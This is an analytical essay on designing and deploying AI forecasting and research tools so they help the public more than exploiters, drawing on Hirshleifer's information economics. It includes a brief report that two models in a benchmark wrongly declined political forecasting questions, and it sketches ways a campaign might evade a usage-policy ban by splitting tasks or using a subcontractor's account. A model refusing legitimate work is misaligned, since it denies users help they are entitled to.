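# Design and deployment choices meant to keep epistemic AI tools defensive

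## What epistemic AI tools are and why their makers want to keep them defensive

An epistemic AI tool is an AI system meant mainly to help people form better-grounded beliefs, for example by producing a forecast, an evidence review or an argument map (a diagram of the claims for and against a position and how they relate). Most of these tools consist of a language model and a surrounding program that plans the research, runs the searches and combines the findings.

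The people who build these tools worry that a tool can cause harm by working well. A good forecast of a disputed election helps voters prepare for the dispute, but it also helps anyone who hopes to start the dispute or profit from it. A tool is *defensive* when it helps people understand their situation and resist being misled more than it helps others exploit or mislead them. A *safeguard* is any design or deployment choice meant to keep a tool defensive: what it shows, who may use it, for which purposes, at what price and how soon.

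### How one output serves a citizen and an exploiter

FutureSearch, a start-up, sells probability estimates for future events, using a system typical of the field. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes such systems as frontier models inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process and lets it delegate parts of the work to subagents. Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and answered 7%. A rival company, Preseen, put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone whose measured forecasting record is exceptional) said 5 to 10%. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, getting an answer of this quality not long ago meant hiring a team of superforecasters, which took weeks and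 cost thousands of dollars.

Political forecasts show the two uses more clearly. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who track the health of American democracy, compared AI forecasts with a survey of 568 experts in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). In both sets of forecasts, the Department of Justice was somewhat likely to investigate or prosecute a high-profile opposition figure in 2027–2028. Charges were likely to follow any investigation, but a conviction was unlikely. A voter who knows this can treat an indictment with reasonable suspicion, and an opposition party can find lawyers early. But an official who wants to damage a rival can conclude from the same estimates that charges are achievable and a conviction probably isn't, and plan to use the charges themselves to hurt the rival.

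A trader needs only a forecast's probability to profit from it. Suppose a contract on Kalshi, an American prediction market, pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 20 cents, while a good forecast puts the chance at 35%. Each contract is then worth 15 cents more than it costs, on average and before fees, until other traders see the forecast and the price moves. This advantage is the forecast's positional value, the part of its worth to its holder that exists only because others lack it. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, though this is his own account, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to report it. On an exchange like this, a trader's winnings come from the people who took the other side.

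A research assistant that writes cited reports gathers information in much the same way, but its user wants the prose and the references more than a probability. FutureSearch's answer on colds came with 212 sources and a written case. Its passage on air cleaning covered the steep costs of refitting buildings and the mixed evidence, and linked to a 2025 randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet light that had found no significant reduction in infections. A school governor with a small budget can read that passage and decide to wait for better trials. A trade association fighting a new ventilation standard could cite only the disappointing trial, leave out that the evidence is mixed, and publish a leaflet in which every sentence is true and has a reference. Lobbyists could always do this, but somebody used to have to spend weeks reading first.

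The third case is an automated analyst of public records, described most clearly in *Design sketches* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought calls the tool automated OSINT, after "open-source intelligence", the practice of working out what is happening from publicly available material. The design has a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. When a news story arrives, an analysis engine relates it to the database and draws new inferences, and a summariser reduces the result to the main points. The user can click on a reported action to get a page on the likely incentives behind it, based on evidence such as financial disclosures, organisational structures and past behaviour.

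An epistemic AI tool could show a constituent that a legislator who suddenly supports a change in procurement rules owns shares in a company that would gain from it. A lobbyist for another company could use the same information to work out what sort of offer the legislator might listen to, and a security service could run the analysis on every journalist in the capital. Forethought argues for building the tool anyway. Investigation by hand is slow and expensive, so large organisations and state intelligence agencies often know more than everyone else, and cheap automation could narrow the gap. Forethought acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private, so those with privileged access keep a large advantage, and that people who know such tools are in use have a new reason to reveal things selectively. Its best guess is that public information leaves enough room for improvement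 to make the tool worthwhile, though it would like someone to stress-test that guess.

Parts of such an analyst already exist. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Preseen feeds its forecasting agents procurement records, satellite imagery, diplomatic flight patterns and enrolments at international schools. Agarwal, who led the company's seed funding round, writes that this system flagged unusual Russian flight activity in December 2025 before any report of it appeared. Preseen is running pilots with some of the world's largest hedge funds. Along with FutureSearch and Mantic, it also supplies forecasts and written reasoning to a page that anyone can search, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). A single company can therefore supply forecasts both to the public and to a fund that trades against the public, on different terms.

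### How good the forecasts are in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and machines, for the first time. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that hosts the cup, also pits teams of professionals against teams of bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*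 announced a near tie on the institute's own benchmark as well. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people, on a scale where giving every event a 50% chance scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the machines have answered different ones since, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

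These results concern questions of the form "will this happen?". Conditional forecasts predict what would follow if, for example, a government took a given action. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them, and the experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 still ranked AI below top superforecasters on such questions. This affects who benefits. So far AI systems are best at plain forecasts, which are the easiest to turn into money. Traders can do very well with those, but someone choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts.

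### The worry as builders state it

Forethought favours building these tools but calls them "double-edged swords" in the same document, warning that they could empower unsavoury actors as much as society at large, or more. It names two kinds of misuse. The first is scheming, since the tools may make it easier to hatch plans that help the planner at everyone else's expense, possibly by illegal means. The official weighing up a prosecution is one example. The second is the use of wealth to gain an advantage. If forecasts keep improving as a user spends more on computation, the richest actors can buy the best ones and use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else, becoming richer still.

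Forethought thinks the tools are most likely to do good if they are broadly distributed. When many people have similar analyses, it is much harder to manipulate a story or to profit from knowing more than others do. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an earlier Forethought essay, adds that if the capabilities become powerful enough, it may be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use them.

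Broad distribution seems to work better against the second kind of misuse than against scheming. A hedge fund's advantage shrinks when everyone has the same forecast. But broad distribution also gives schemers the tool, and their likely victims benefit only if they ask the right question in time and can act on the answer. Forethought expects the overall effect to be positive, but describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

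Forethought hopes these tools will be widely distributed, but it expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because getting the most out of the tools may take a lot of time and a large computing budget. The public would mainly benefit indirectly, through search engines or news articles with the analysis built in. If that is right, broad distribution will not happen unless somebody arranges it.

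The evidence that wealth buys better foresight is mixed. At $8 a question, price hardly keeps anyone out. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, which limits how long a specialist can stay ahead. But six months is a long time in a market, and the winning streak on Kalshi took seven months. Preseen's collection of flight and satellite data is also harder to copy than a clever prompt.

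Makers have different reasons to keep these tools defensive. Forethought hopes that better foresight will help societies through a period in which AI changes faster than people can follow, and a tool that mostly served insiders would defeat that purpose. It also has a commercial reason, since it calls trust the central challenge for adoption, and newspapers and ministries have little reason to trust a tool that also serves the people they are scrutinizing. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy about very accurate ones coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. Other makers sell to whoever pays. Agarwal's account of Preseen's market begins with investment funds, reinsurers and intelligence analysts, and does not mention the public.

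### What "defensive" does and does not mean

A tool is defensive if it helps people trying to understand their situation more than it helps those who would exploit them. This depends on how the tool is deployed, so the same model can be defensive on a public website but not as a private feed to three trading desks.

An accurate tool isn't necessarily defensive, because better forecasts can help both sides, and how much each side gains depends on who gets them. Agarwal argues that public scores kept by other people are the only evidence that matters in the forecasting business. Such scores are good evidence that Preseen's probabilities are credible, but they don't show who is trading on those probabilities. A tool also doesn't have to be outstanding to be defensive. Forethought points out that a forecaster that is mediocre by superforecaster standards could still improve on intuition and punditry,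 which most people use now.

"Defensive" also differs from "safe". A safe AI system, in the usual sense, does not help anyone build a weapon or act against its developer's intentions. The page on the legislator's shares is safe in this sense because it contains only public facts and inferences from them, but the lobbyist can still use it. A tool that refused every question about politics would be very safe, but the constituent would learn nothing from it.

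Price is also a poor guide to whether a tool is defensive. A free forecast is more useful to someone with money to bet and staff to follow it up than to someone with neither, while a newspaper that pays $8 for a forecast and prints it is using a paid tool defensively.

The closest existing measure is what Forethought calls asymmetric persuasion, the ratio of how well an AI can persuade people of true things to how well it can persuade them of anything. A high ratio is a good sign. But the measure misses much of what worries builders, because neither the trade association's leaflet nor the trader's purchase requires anyone to believe something false.

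### Four proposed safeguards

Open publication of forecasts gives everyone the same probabilities, not just a small group of buyers. Source traceability lets a reader follow each claim in an output to its evidence. A rule against political campaign use, which a provider writes into its usage policy (its terms on what customers may do with the tool), forbids campaigns from using the tool for their own persuasion. How much the rule hinders them depends partly on the bypass cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in getting the same output another way. Access tiers give a class of users, here public-interest users such as journalists and watchdog groups, their own price, usage limits, capabilities or start date.

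## How to test a safeguard before adopting it

Any of these safeguards can sound sensible and still hinder the wrong people, or help nobody. Whoever is choosing one can find out a good deal in advance by working through five steps:

1. Name the user you want to hinder or help.
2. Find that user's substitute, the next best option open to someone who is refused the tool, including doing without.
3. Estimate the user's bypass cost, in money, time and risk.
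4. Count the burden on legitimate users.
5. Decide what observation would show the safeguard working.

"Bad actors" is too vague for step 1, because a hedge fund and a teenager with a grudge have different budgets and different alternatives. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the party that an AI system affects, but they also point out that one system can favour attackers in one area of use and defenders in another. A verdict on the tool in general therefore won't settle much, and the test needs to specify a particular user and task.

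That user may switch to another company's product. Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind all have systems roughly level with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, so a trader turned away by one company may be able to use another's system. A rich client can hire human professionals. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without the developer's supervision, so no provider can refuse anyone access to it.

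To estimate how much effort and risk it takes to bypass a safeguard, it helps to write down the easiest realistic route. A campaign might open an account in a subcontractor's name, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The risk is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the user would lose if caught.

The burden in step 4 includes wrongful refusals, identity checks and delays. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) came across wrongful refusals by accident in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They gave eight models 287 forecasting questions, and two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined some of the political ones. Nobody in that test was running a campaign, and a watchdog group asking the same questions would probably have been refused too.

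For step 5, the number of accounts a provider has blocked is a poor observation, since it rises whether or not those users found another way in. A provider could pay someone to try to get round the rule and record the hours and dollars it took. If people resell access, the resale price directly estimates the bypass cost. A reviewer can read a random sample of refusals and count the mistaken ones. It is best to write down beforehand which results would lead the provider to drop the rule, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

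### The most a restriction can cost its target

Let *V* be what the tool is worth to the restricted user and *S* what the substitute is worth, both after paying for them, and let *B* be the bypass cost. The user can switch, which leaves them with *S*, or bypass, which leaves them with *V − B*. They will take the better of the two, so their loss is

*V* − max(*S*, *V − B*) = min(*V − S*, *B*).

The target's loss from the restriction equals the tool's advantage over the substitute or the burden of bypassing the restriction, whichever is smaller. The loss is therefore zero if a free substitute is just as good, even under strict enforcement, or if bypassing is no burden, even when the tool is much better than the substitute. In practice, this is an upper bound, because any other way around the restriction that the provider missed can only reduce the loss.

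Positional value makes *S* hard to measure with a benchmark. In the Kalshi example, the contract was priced at 20 cents and the forecast was 35%. A substitute that produces the same forecast a day later, after other traders have pushed the price to 35 cents, is just as accurate but worth nothing to a trader. The delay makes almost no difference to a civic group that only wants to know whether to prepare for the event. Restrictions can also increase positional value. If a provider bans half the traders from using a forecaster, its forecasts become more valuable to the other half.

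The bound doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. A user who bypasses a ban loses *B* and then does everything they had planned, so the public gains roughly nothing. In other cases, a small loss to the user can come with a large benefit to someone else. Someone idly thinking of using an automated analyst to dig up a neighbour's past might value the tool at $5 and give up at the first refusal, which spares the neighbour far more than $5 worth of trouble.

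Small frictions still matter because casual users often don't look for alternatives. The formula assumes a user who knows the options and compares them, as a consultancy would. A refusal, a $20 fee or a form that asks for an employer's name will stop some people who could easily have got past it, and their loss can then exceed the bound. So a rule that barely slows down professionals may be worth having if the worry is casual misuse.

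### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a consultancy wants to use an epistemic AI tool to plan a misleading campaign, which the provider's rules forbid. The tool is worth $100,000 to the consultancy and an open-weight substitute is worth $90,000, so switching would cost it $10,000. To bypass the ban, it would pay an intermediary $500, spend ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour, and run a 5% risk of losing a $30,000 contract, for an expected cost of $3,000. Bypassing is cheaper than switching, so the ban costs the consultancy $3,000.

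The provider enforces the ban by making the tool refuse requests that look like campaign work, and the tool sometimes refuses civic groups by mistake. The misleading campaign still goes ahead, and if 500 groups lose $200 each, their combined loss is $100,000, over thirty times the consultancy's.

As long as bypassing the ban is this cheap, changing the substitute's quality cannot make the ban work. If the substitute were worth only $50,000, the consultancy would still lose $3,000, because it was never going to use the substitute.

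Now suppose the provider uses identity checks and contractual penalties to raise the bypass cost to $60,000 and, optimistically, that this adds nothing to the civic groups' burden. Suppose also that the campaign would do $400,000 of harm to the public with the full tool, and that if the consultancy uses a less valuable substitute, the harm falls in proportion.

| Value of the substitute | What the consultancy does | Its loss | Harm prevented | Verdict against a $100,000 burden |
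|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | Switches | $10,000 | $40,000 | Not worth it |
| $75,000 | Switches | $25,000 | $100,000 | Breaks even |
| $50,000 | Switches | $50,000 | $200,000 | Worth it |
| $20,000 | Bypasses | $60,000 | About $0 | Not worth it |

The ban passes the test only when the substitute is worth between $40,000 and $75,000. Below $40,000, restricted users do better by paying $60,000 to bypass the ban than by using the substitute. A provider whose tool is far better than the alternatives therefore needs the strictest enforcement, because its restricted users gain the most from bypassing the rules.

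### How good the substitutes are in late 2026

On general ability, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the open-weight leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. This longer lag matters to users whose employer or government forbids Chinese models.

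These lags vary over time and by subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry measured a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI. The substitutes are cheaper, though. In September, the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

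General indexes are only a rough guide to forecasting, where the gap between models may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and sources, and scored them on ForecastBench's 100-point scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. GPT-6 Astra came first with 58.4. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58.0, and Kimi K3 scored 57.2, about level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 57.5. Without search, Kimi K3 scored only 51.4. Models that read more pages per question tended to gain more from searching (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the gain had little to do with how well they forecast unaided. A user limited to a weaker model can apparently make up much of the difference by having it read more.

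Another test is less favourable to open-weight models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt. The best bot, using GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points per question, and the best open-weight bot, using DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 7.2. The margins of error overlap, so the gap could be due to chance.

The program around the model seems to matter more than the choice between those two models. None of those 65 bots made the top ten of the main Metaculus tournament, where outside developers entered systems of their own design and the winner averaged 18.9. Anyone can copy some of these designs, such as the bot that placed 11th out of 173, which has public code but runs on frontier models. Specialised training is another option. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 forecasting questions tied with Claude Opus 4.5, which is now a year old, with error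 scores of 0.254 and 0.256 respectively. The small model cost roughly one cent per question, about 5% of the cost of running Opus.

Where a question has an active betting market, the market price is a free substitute for an AI forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Research tools made all twelve more accurate, but none matched the market's prices. In the test by Wang and colleagues, however, the best agents did as well as the market on 54 questions. A price may be enough for a newspaper or a civic group, but not for a trader, who can't profit by agreeing with the market.

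The gap between open and closed models looks wider for research assistants, but it is harder to measure. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the relevant knowledge on a topic each assistant's report covered. Claude Opus 5 reached 57.0%, and two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M3, reached 45.3%. But Claude searched the live web, while the open models searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia that was also the source of the scoring criteria. Qwen3.8 Max, the only model tested both ways, scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% with the Wikipedia copy. The search set-up alone can therefore change a score by about as much as the gap between the open and closed models. In an earlier test, reported in *QUEST* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter open research agent matched or slightly beat some closed ones on several benchmarks.

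These figures don't convert directly into dollars, but they suggest when a ban would have an effect. If a forecasting tool consists of a frontier model, a search engine and a well-designed program, its advantage over a substitute is probably small for most users. If it also draws on hard-to-get data, as Preseen's does, a better open-weight model won't close the gap. A three-month lead covers the last weeks of an election campaign, so a restriction may still be useful during the campaign even if it is pointless a few months later.

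### Restricting a user and spreading a benefit

The bound applies to safeguards that restrict someone, such as a rule against campaign use. It doesn't apply to open publication and source traceability, which give people information they didn't have. A public forecast, for example, has no restriction to bypass. A trader who had been profiting from a private copy loses that advantage once everyone can see the forecast, and can't regain it by hiring a subcontractor.

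Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about developing AI applications, though not about access rules. Slowing a harmful application is hard because if one developer holds back, another can step in. Speeding up a good one takes no consensus and makes fewer enemies. Forethought still supports some effort to slow risky applications but considers it less promising.

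Offering a benefit widely can fail because too few people use it. The total gain is roughly the number of eligible users, times the share who use what they are offered, times *V − S* for each user. If free access would be worth $200 to each of 500 civic groups, it is worth $100,000 when all of them use it and $5,000 when 25 do. The people with the most to gain may also be the hardest to reach. Corsi and colleagues list low technical expertise, language barriers and poor internet connections among the reasons some communities can't use AI to defend themselves. The same obstacles would keep them from running an open-weight model, so they often have no substitute.

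Free access to a specialised tool adds little if ordinary chatbots will soon do the same job at a similar price. Forethought similarly argues that investing in useful applications is worthwhile mainly if the benefit arrives at a crucial time or keeps compounding, because the market may supply the same thing a year or two later. A free forecasting service that opens six months before a disputed election could be worthwhile even if everyone has an equivalent a year later.

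Some safeguards both spread a benefit and restrict people. An access tier for journalists does the first through its discount and the second by checking who counts as a journalist, so each part needs its own test. The number of sign-ups is weak evidence that the discount spreads the benefit. Better evidence is how many eligible users come back after the first month, and whether they can point to a story they checked or a decision they changed because of the tool.

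## Deciding whether to publish forecasts or sell them privately

A company with a good forecast can publish it or sell it as a private signal, which is a forecast or indicator that only a few buyers receive. Those buyers will often pay more for exclusivity than the whole public would pay for access, for reasons economists worked out long before AI could make forecasts.

### Hirshleifer's corn economy

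In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a world with a single good, corn, and many identical people. Each person has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units in state *a* (a good harvest, say), with probability 0.6, or 80 units in state *b*, with probability 0.4. People can't store corn or grow more, so they can only trade claims on next year's corn. A claim on *a* delivers one unit if *a* happens and nothing otherwise, much like a Kalshi contract.

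A person's satisfaction, or utility, is the natural logarithm of the corn they eat now plus the natural logarithm of the corn they eat next year, so an extra unit matters most to someone who has little. While nobody knows which state is coming, each person's expected utility is

ln 100 + 0.6 ln 200 + 0.4 ln 80 = 9.537.

Prices settle where nobody wants to trade. A claim on *a* costs 0.3 units of present corn and a claim on *b* costs 0.5. The claim on *b* costs more, although *b* is less likely, because corn is more valuable in a lean year. At these prices, each person's wealth is 100 + (0.3 × 200) + (0.5 × 80) = 200 units of present corn.

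Suppose that one person finds out for certain which state is coming and tells nobody. If it is *a*, her 80 claims on *b* are worthless, but because nobody else knows that, she can sell them for 40 units and buy 133.3 more claims on *a*. Next year she eats 333.3 units instead of 200. If it is *b*, she sells her 200 claims on *a* for 60 units, buys 120 more claims on *b* and eats 200 units while everyone else eats 80. Weighting these outcomes by 0.6 and 0.4 gives her an expected utility of 10.210.

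She can do better still by speculating. When she learns that *a* is coming, she spends her entire wealth on 666.7 claims on *a*, and only then announces the news. The announcement raises the price of a claim on *a* from 0.3 to 0.5 and her wealth from 200 to 333.3. She sells half of the claims to eat 166.7 units now and keeps the rest. If *b* is coming, the same strategy raises her wealth to 500. Her expected utility is now 10.883.

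If everyone learns at once which state will occur, only prices change. Claims on the state that won't occur become worthless and the other claims rise in price. But everyone still has the same holdings as everyone else, so no one has a reason to trade, and consumption stays the same.

| Who learns the state in advance | Eats in state *a* (now, next year) | Eats in state *b* (now, next year) | Expected utility |
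|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.537 |
| One person, who rearranges her own claims | 100, 333.3 | 100, 200 | 10.210 |
| One person, who also speculates | 166.7, 333.3 | 250, 200 | 10.883 |
| Everyone | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.537 |

The secret is worth as much to her as having 40% more corn in both years, and if she speculates, it is worth almost as much as having twice the corn. It is worth nothing to the community as a whole, because the total amount of corn is fixed. Whatever she gains comes out of other people's share, and any effort she put into finding out the secret was wasted from everyone else's point of view.

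Hirshleifer mentions that selling the secret is even more lucrative than betting on it, because a speculator can bet only what she owns, while a seller can also profit from her customers' wealth. But anyone can claim to know the future, so buyers need some proof. AI forecasting companies can now supply it by entering a public contest such as the Metaculus Cup, where they show their skill on questions whose answers they give away. A good record there can make it easier to sell private forecasts on other questions.

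### When people can act on the news

Hirshleifer then adds production. Each person can give up one unit of present corn to get 2.5 extra units next year, but has to choose in advance whether the extra corn will arrive in state *a* or state *b*. A farmer makes a similar choice between a field that does well in wet years and one that does well in dry years.

At the original prices, 2.5 claims on *a* are worth 0.75 units of present corn, less than the one unit needed to produce them, while 2.5 claims on *b* are worth 1.25. Everyone therefore invests for *b*. Each person has 99 units now and will have 200 in state *a* or 82.5 in state *b*.

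If everyone learns that *a* is coming, the price of claims on *a* rises to about 0.5 and everyone invests for *a* instead. They eat 202.5 units next year rather than 200. The extra 2.5 units come from better farming, not from a neighbour, so public foreknowledge now has social value.

But someone who learns the same thing in secret still invests for *b*, even though she knows that this crop will never arrive, because other people don't know it yet and she can sell 2.5 claims on *b* for more than she would get for 2.5 claims on *a*. She exchanges all 82.5 of her claims on *b* for 137.5 claims on *a* and eats 337.5 units. She makes a large profit, but the community's investment is as badly directed as before.

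The holdings in this example give a person an expected utility of 9.539 when nobody knows the state, 9.547 when everyone does, and 10.212 when only that person does. Being the only one to know is worth about ninety times as much to a person as having everyone know. In a town of a thousand people, the public gains would add up to about eleven times the private gain, but each resident would pay very little for their own share. A forecaster looking for customers would therefore do much better selling the forecast privately to one person.

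These ratios depend on the numbers Hirshleifer chose, and he did not conclude that private information is always wasteful once production is possible. If the informed person speculates or resells what she knows, prices start to move and some investment shifts in the right direction. The model also assumes perfect markets and a single informed person whose trades are too small to affect prices, whereas a hedge fund can be big enough to move them.

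### Selling car counts to hedge funds

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how shops were doing. In 2011, RS Metrics began selling investors similar counts, made by software from satellite images. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affected the stock market.

Their data covered 67,078 shops belonging to 44 large American retailers from 2011 to 2017, with 4.7 million daily observations. For each retailer and quarter, they calculated the share of parking spaces that were filled and compared it with the same quarter a year earlier. A fall in this share was an especially good sign that the retailer would soon report poor results. Access cost an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and processing the data was also expensive. Customers were typically a select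 group of hedge funds. Many financial analysts and mutual fund managers did not use the data, partly because it was expensive and difficult to work with.

Trading on the counts was profitable. In the three days around a quarterly earnings report, shares in retailers with unusually full car parks beat the market by 1.6%, and shares in retailers with unusually empty ones lagged it by nearly 3%, after allowing for the fees that short sellers pay. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. In the five trading days before a bad report, they borrowed substantially more of the retailer's shares, while individual investors were net buyers.

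Short sellers might have been good at spotting weak retailers even without satellite data. To find out what the data added, Katona and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing retailers that RS Metrics covered with similar retailers that it didn't, before and after the coverage began. Any other change across the whole sector, such as cheaper trading, should have affected both groups and cancelled out.

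After coverage began, short sellers profited more from betting against retailers with bad news, and individual investors' purchases predicted the coming results less well. The covered shares also became less liquid, and so more expensive to trade, around earnings reports. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, and each trade moved the price further. Dealers typically widen this gap when they fear that a trader knows more than they do, which raises costs for every investor, including those who have never heard of RS Metrics.

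On average, Katona and colleagues found no detectable improvement in price discovery, the process by which share prices come to reflect the truth. Faster price discovery would have been the obvious defence of the hedge funds. Most of the gains from trading on the car counts came on the announcement days, when everyone got the news.

This comes close to Hirshleifer's pure exchange case. The retailer was going to publish its results anyway, but for a few days or weeks beforehand, some people knew roughly what they would be and traded with others who didn't.

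### Giving satellite maps to everyone

NASA started the Landsat satellite programme, whose images are public. Mining companies can use them to look for geological features that suggest gold. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) measured how much the images helped and who benefited.

Nagaraj compared places that got usable Landsat maps early with places that got them later. Landsat covered regions at different times for reasons that had little to do with gold, and clouds spoiled some of the images. If the programme had photographed the most promising regions first, comparing mapped regions with unmapped ones could have been misleading.

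The rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after a region was mapped, and the share going to new entrants, which the industry calls "juniors", rose from about 10% to 25%. If that is a share of discoveries, both groups made more discoveries after mapping, and juniors gained far more in proportion. For every ten finds before the maps, juniors made one and established companies made nine. Of the almost twenty finds afterwards, juniors made about five and established companies about fifteen.

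### Why the studies don't settle the choice

The data in the two results had different uses, so comparing them doesn't show that selling data hurts people and publishing it helps them. A hedge fund uses car counts to trade existing shares, and if it gains, somebody else usually loses, whereas a mining company uses a map to dig up gold that nobody had before.

If RS Metrics had published its counts, individual investors might have stopped buying shares just before bad reports. That would have been well worth having, but the shops would have sold no more goods. If NASA had sold its Landsat images to three large mining companies, those companies would presumably still have used them to find some gold. Hirshleifer's informed farmer has no reason to change what she plants because she can sell claims on any crop before it fails. An explorer has no comparable market for betting on whether a particular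 hill contains gold, so even private images lead to real exploration. The benefit of openness in the Landsat case is therefore only the extra gold that people found because the images weren't limited to a few buyers, and Nagaraj's before-and-after figure doesn't measure that.

Hirshleifer also distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early access to what everyone will eventually learn, such as tomorrow's weather or a retailer's quarterly results, so its only advantage is timing. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it. The car counts were foreknowledge and the gold deposits were discoveries. Most AI forecasts are foreknowledge, so the retail study is the closer precedent for them. An evidence review in which reviewers find a neglected treatment has more in common with the gold maps.

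The best evidence for public data is about gold, and the doubling of discoveries overstates how much better off the world became. Some newly found gold ends up in electronics, but some only makes existing gold slightly less valuable. Hirshleifer compared wasteful spending on foreknowledge to mining gold to increase the money supply, which is wasteful because a smaller amount of money works just as well once prices adjust.

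### Who sells AI forecasts, and to whom

Mantic, a London company, launched publicly in August 2025 with $4 million in funding. UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025) describes its intended customers as businesses and governments that want warning of disruptions, and one of the company's sample questions was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. According to Tech.eu (2025), Mantic also offered to help leaders anticipate their competitors' moves. A shipping company could use the Hormuz forecast to reroute its tankers, which is productive in Hirshleifer's sense, whereas an oil trader could use it to buy oil from people who hadn't seen the forecast.

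FutureSearch and Preseen both trade on their own forecasts and supply them to others. Alexander says Preseen is the company behind the seven-month winning streak on Kalshi and reports that FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market. One founder at a conference Alexander attended put the margin at 25%, with a portfolio designed to make money whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes these accounts but grants that luck could explain the 25%.

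Some companies build AI that trades instead of selling forecasts. EquiLibre, a Prague laboratory with three founders from DeepMind, uses technology they developed to beat people at poker. StrictlyVC reports that it now works on stock trading for quantitative hedge funds and is valued at $500 million. Its output is a stream of trades, which would be of little use to citizens if published.

Epochal, a newer company that three co-founders of xAI launched on November 24, 2026, sells tools to other forecasters. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026), its first product, Time Portal, gives AI agents an archive of almost thirty years of the web so that they can practise forecasting past events without seeing how they turned out. If many developers can train on such an archive, good forecasting should become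 more common and any one company's private signal less valuable. But the archive might also lead to more companies selling private signals.

A company that can reliably beat the market might still sell forecasts at $8 each, for two reasons that Hirshleifer gives. A speculator can stake only the money it has, which may not be much, and most future events have no market to bet in. Nobody could have traded directly on FutureSearch's forecast about colds in 2040, for example. Both constraints are getting weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that financial institutions now use prediction markets to hedge risks and trade on economic events, and that the start-up River Markets has raised $8.5 million for a platform on which professionals can trade across several of these markets. As more events become tradable, more forecasts gain positional value, including forecasts that were once useful only for planning.

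Investment on this scale doesn't prove that the forecasts are worth that much to society. Hirshleifer illustrates the problem with a horse race that costs $100 to run and shows which horse is fastest, a fact worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, so he won't pay for the race alone. But two owners who are each sure of their own horse will split the cost. Some of the money now going into AI forecasting probably comes from investors who each believe that their own system will beat the others.

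### Do prices eventually inform everyone?

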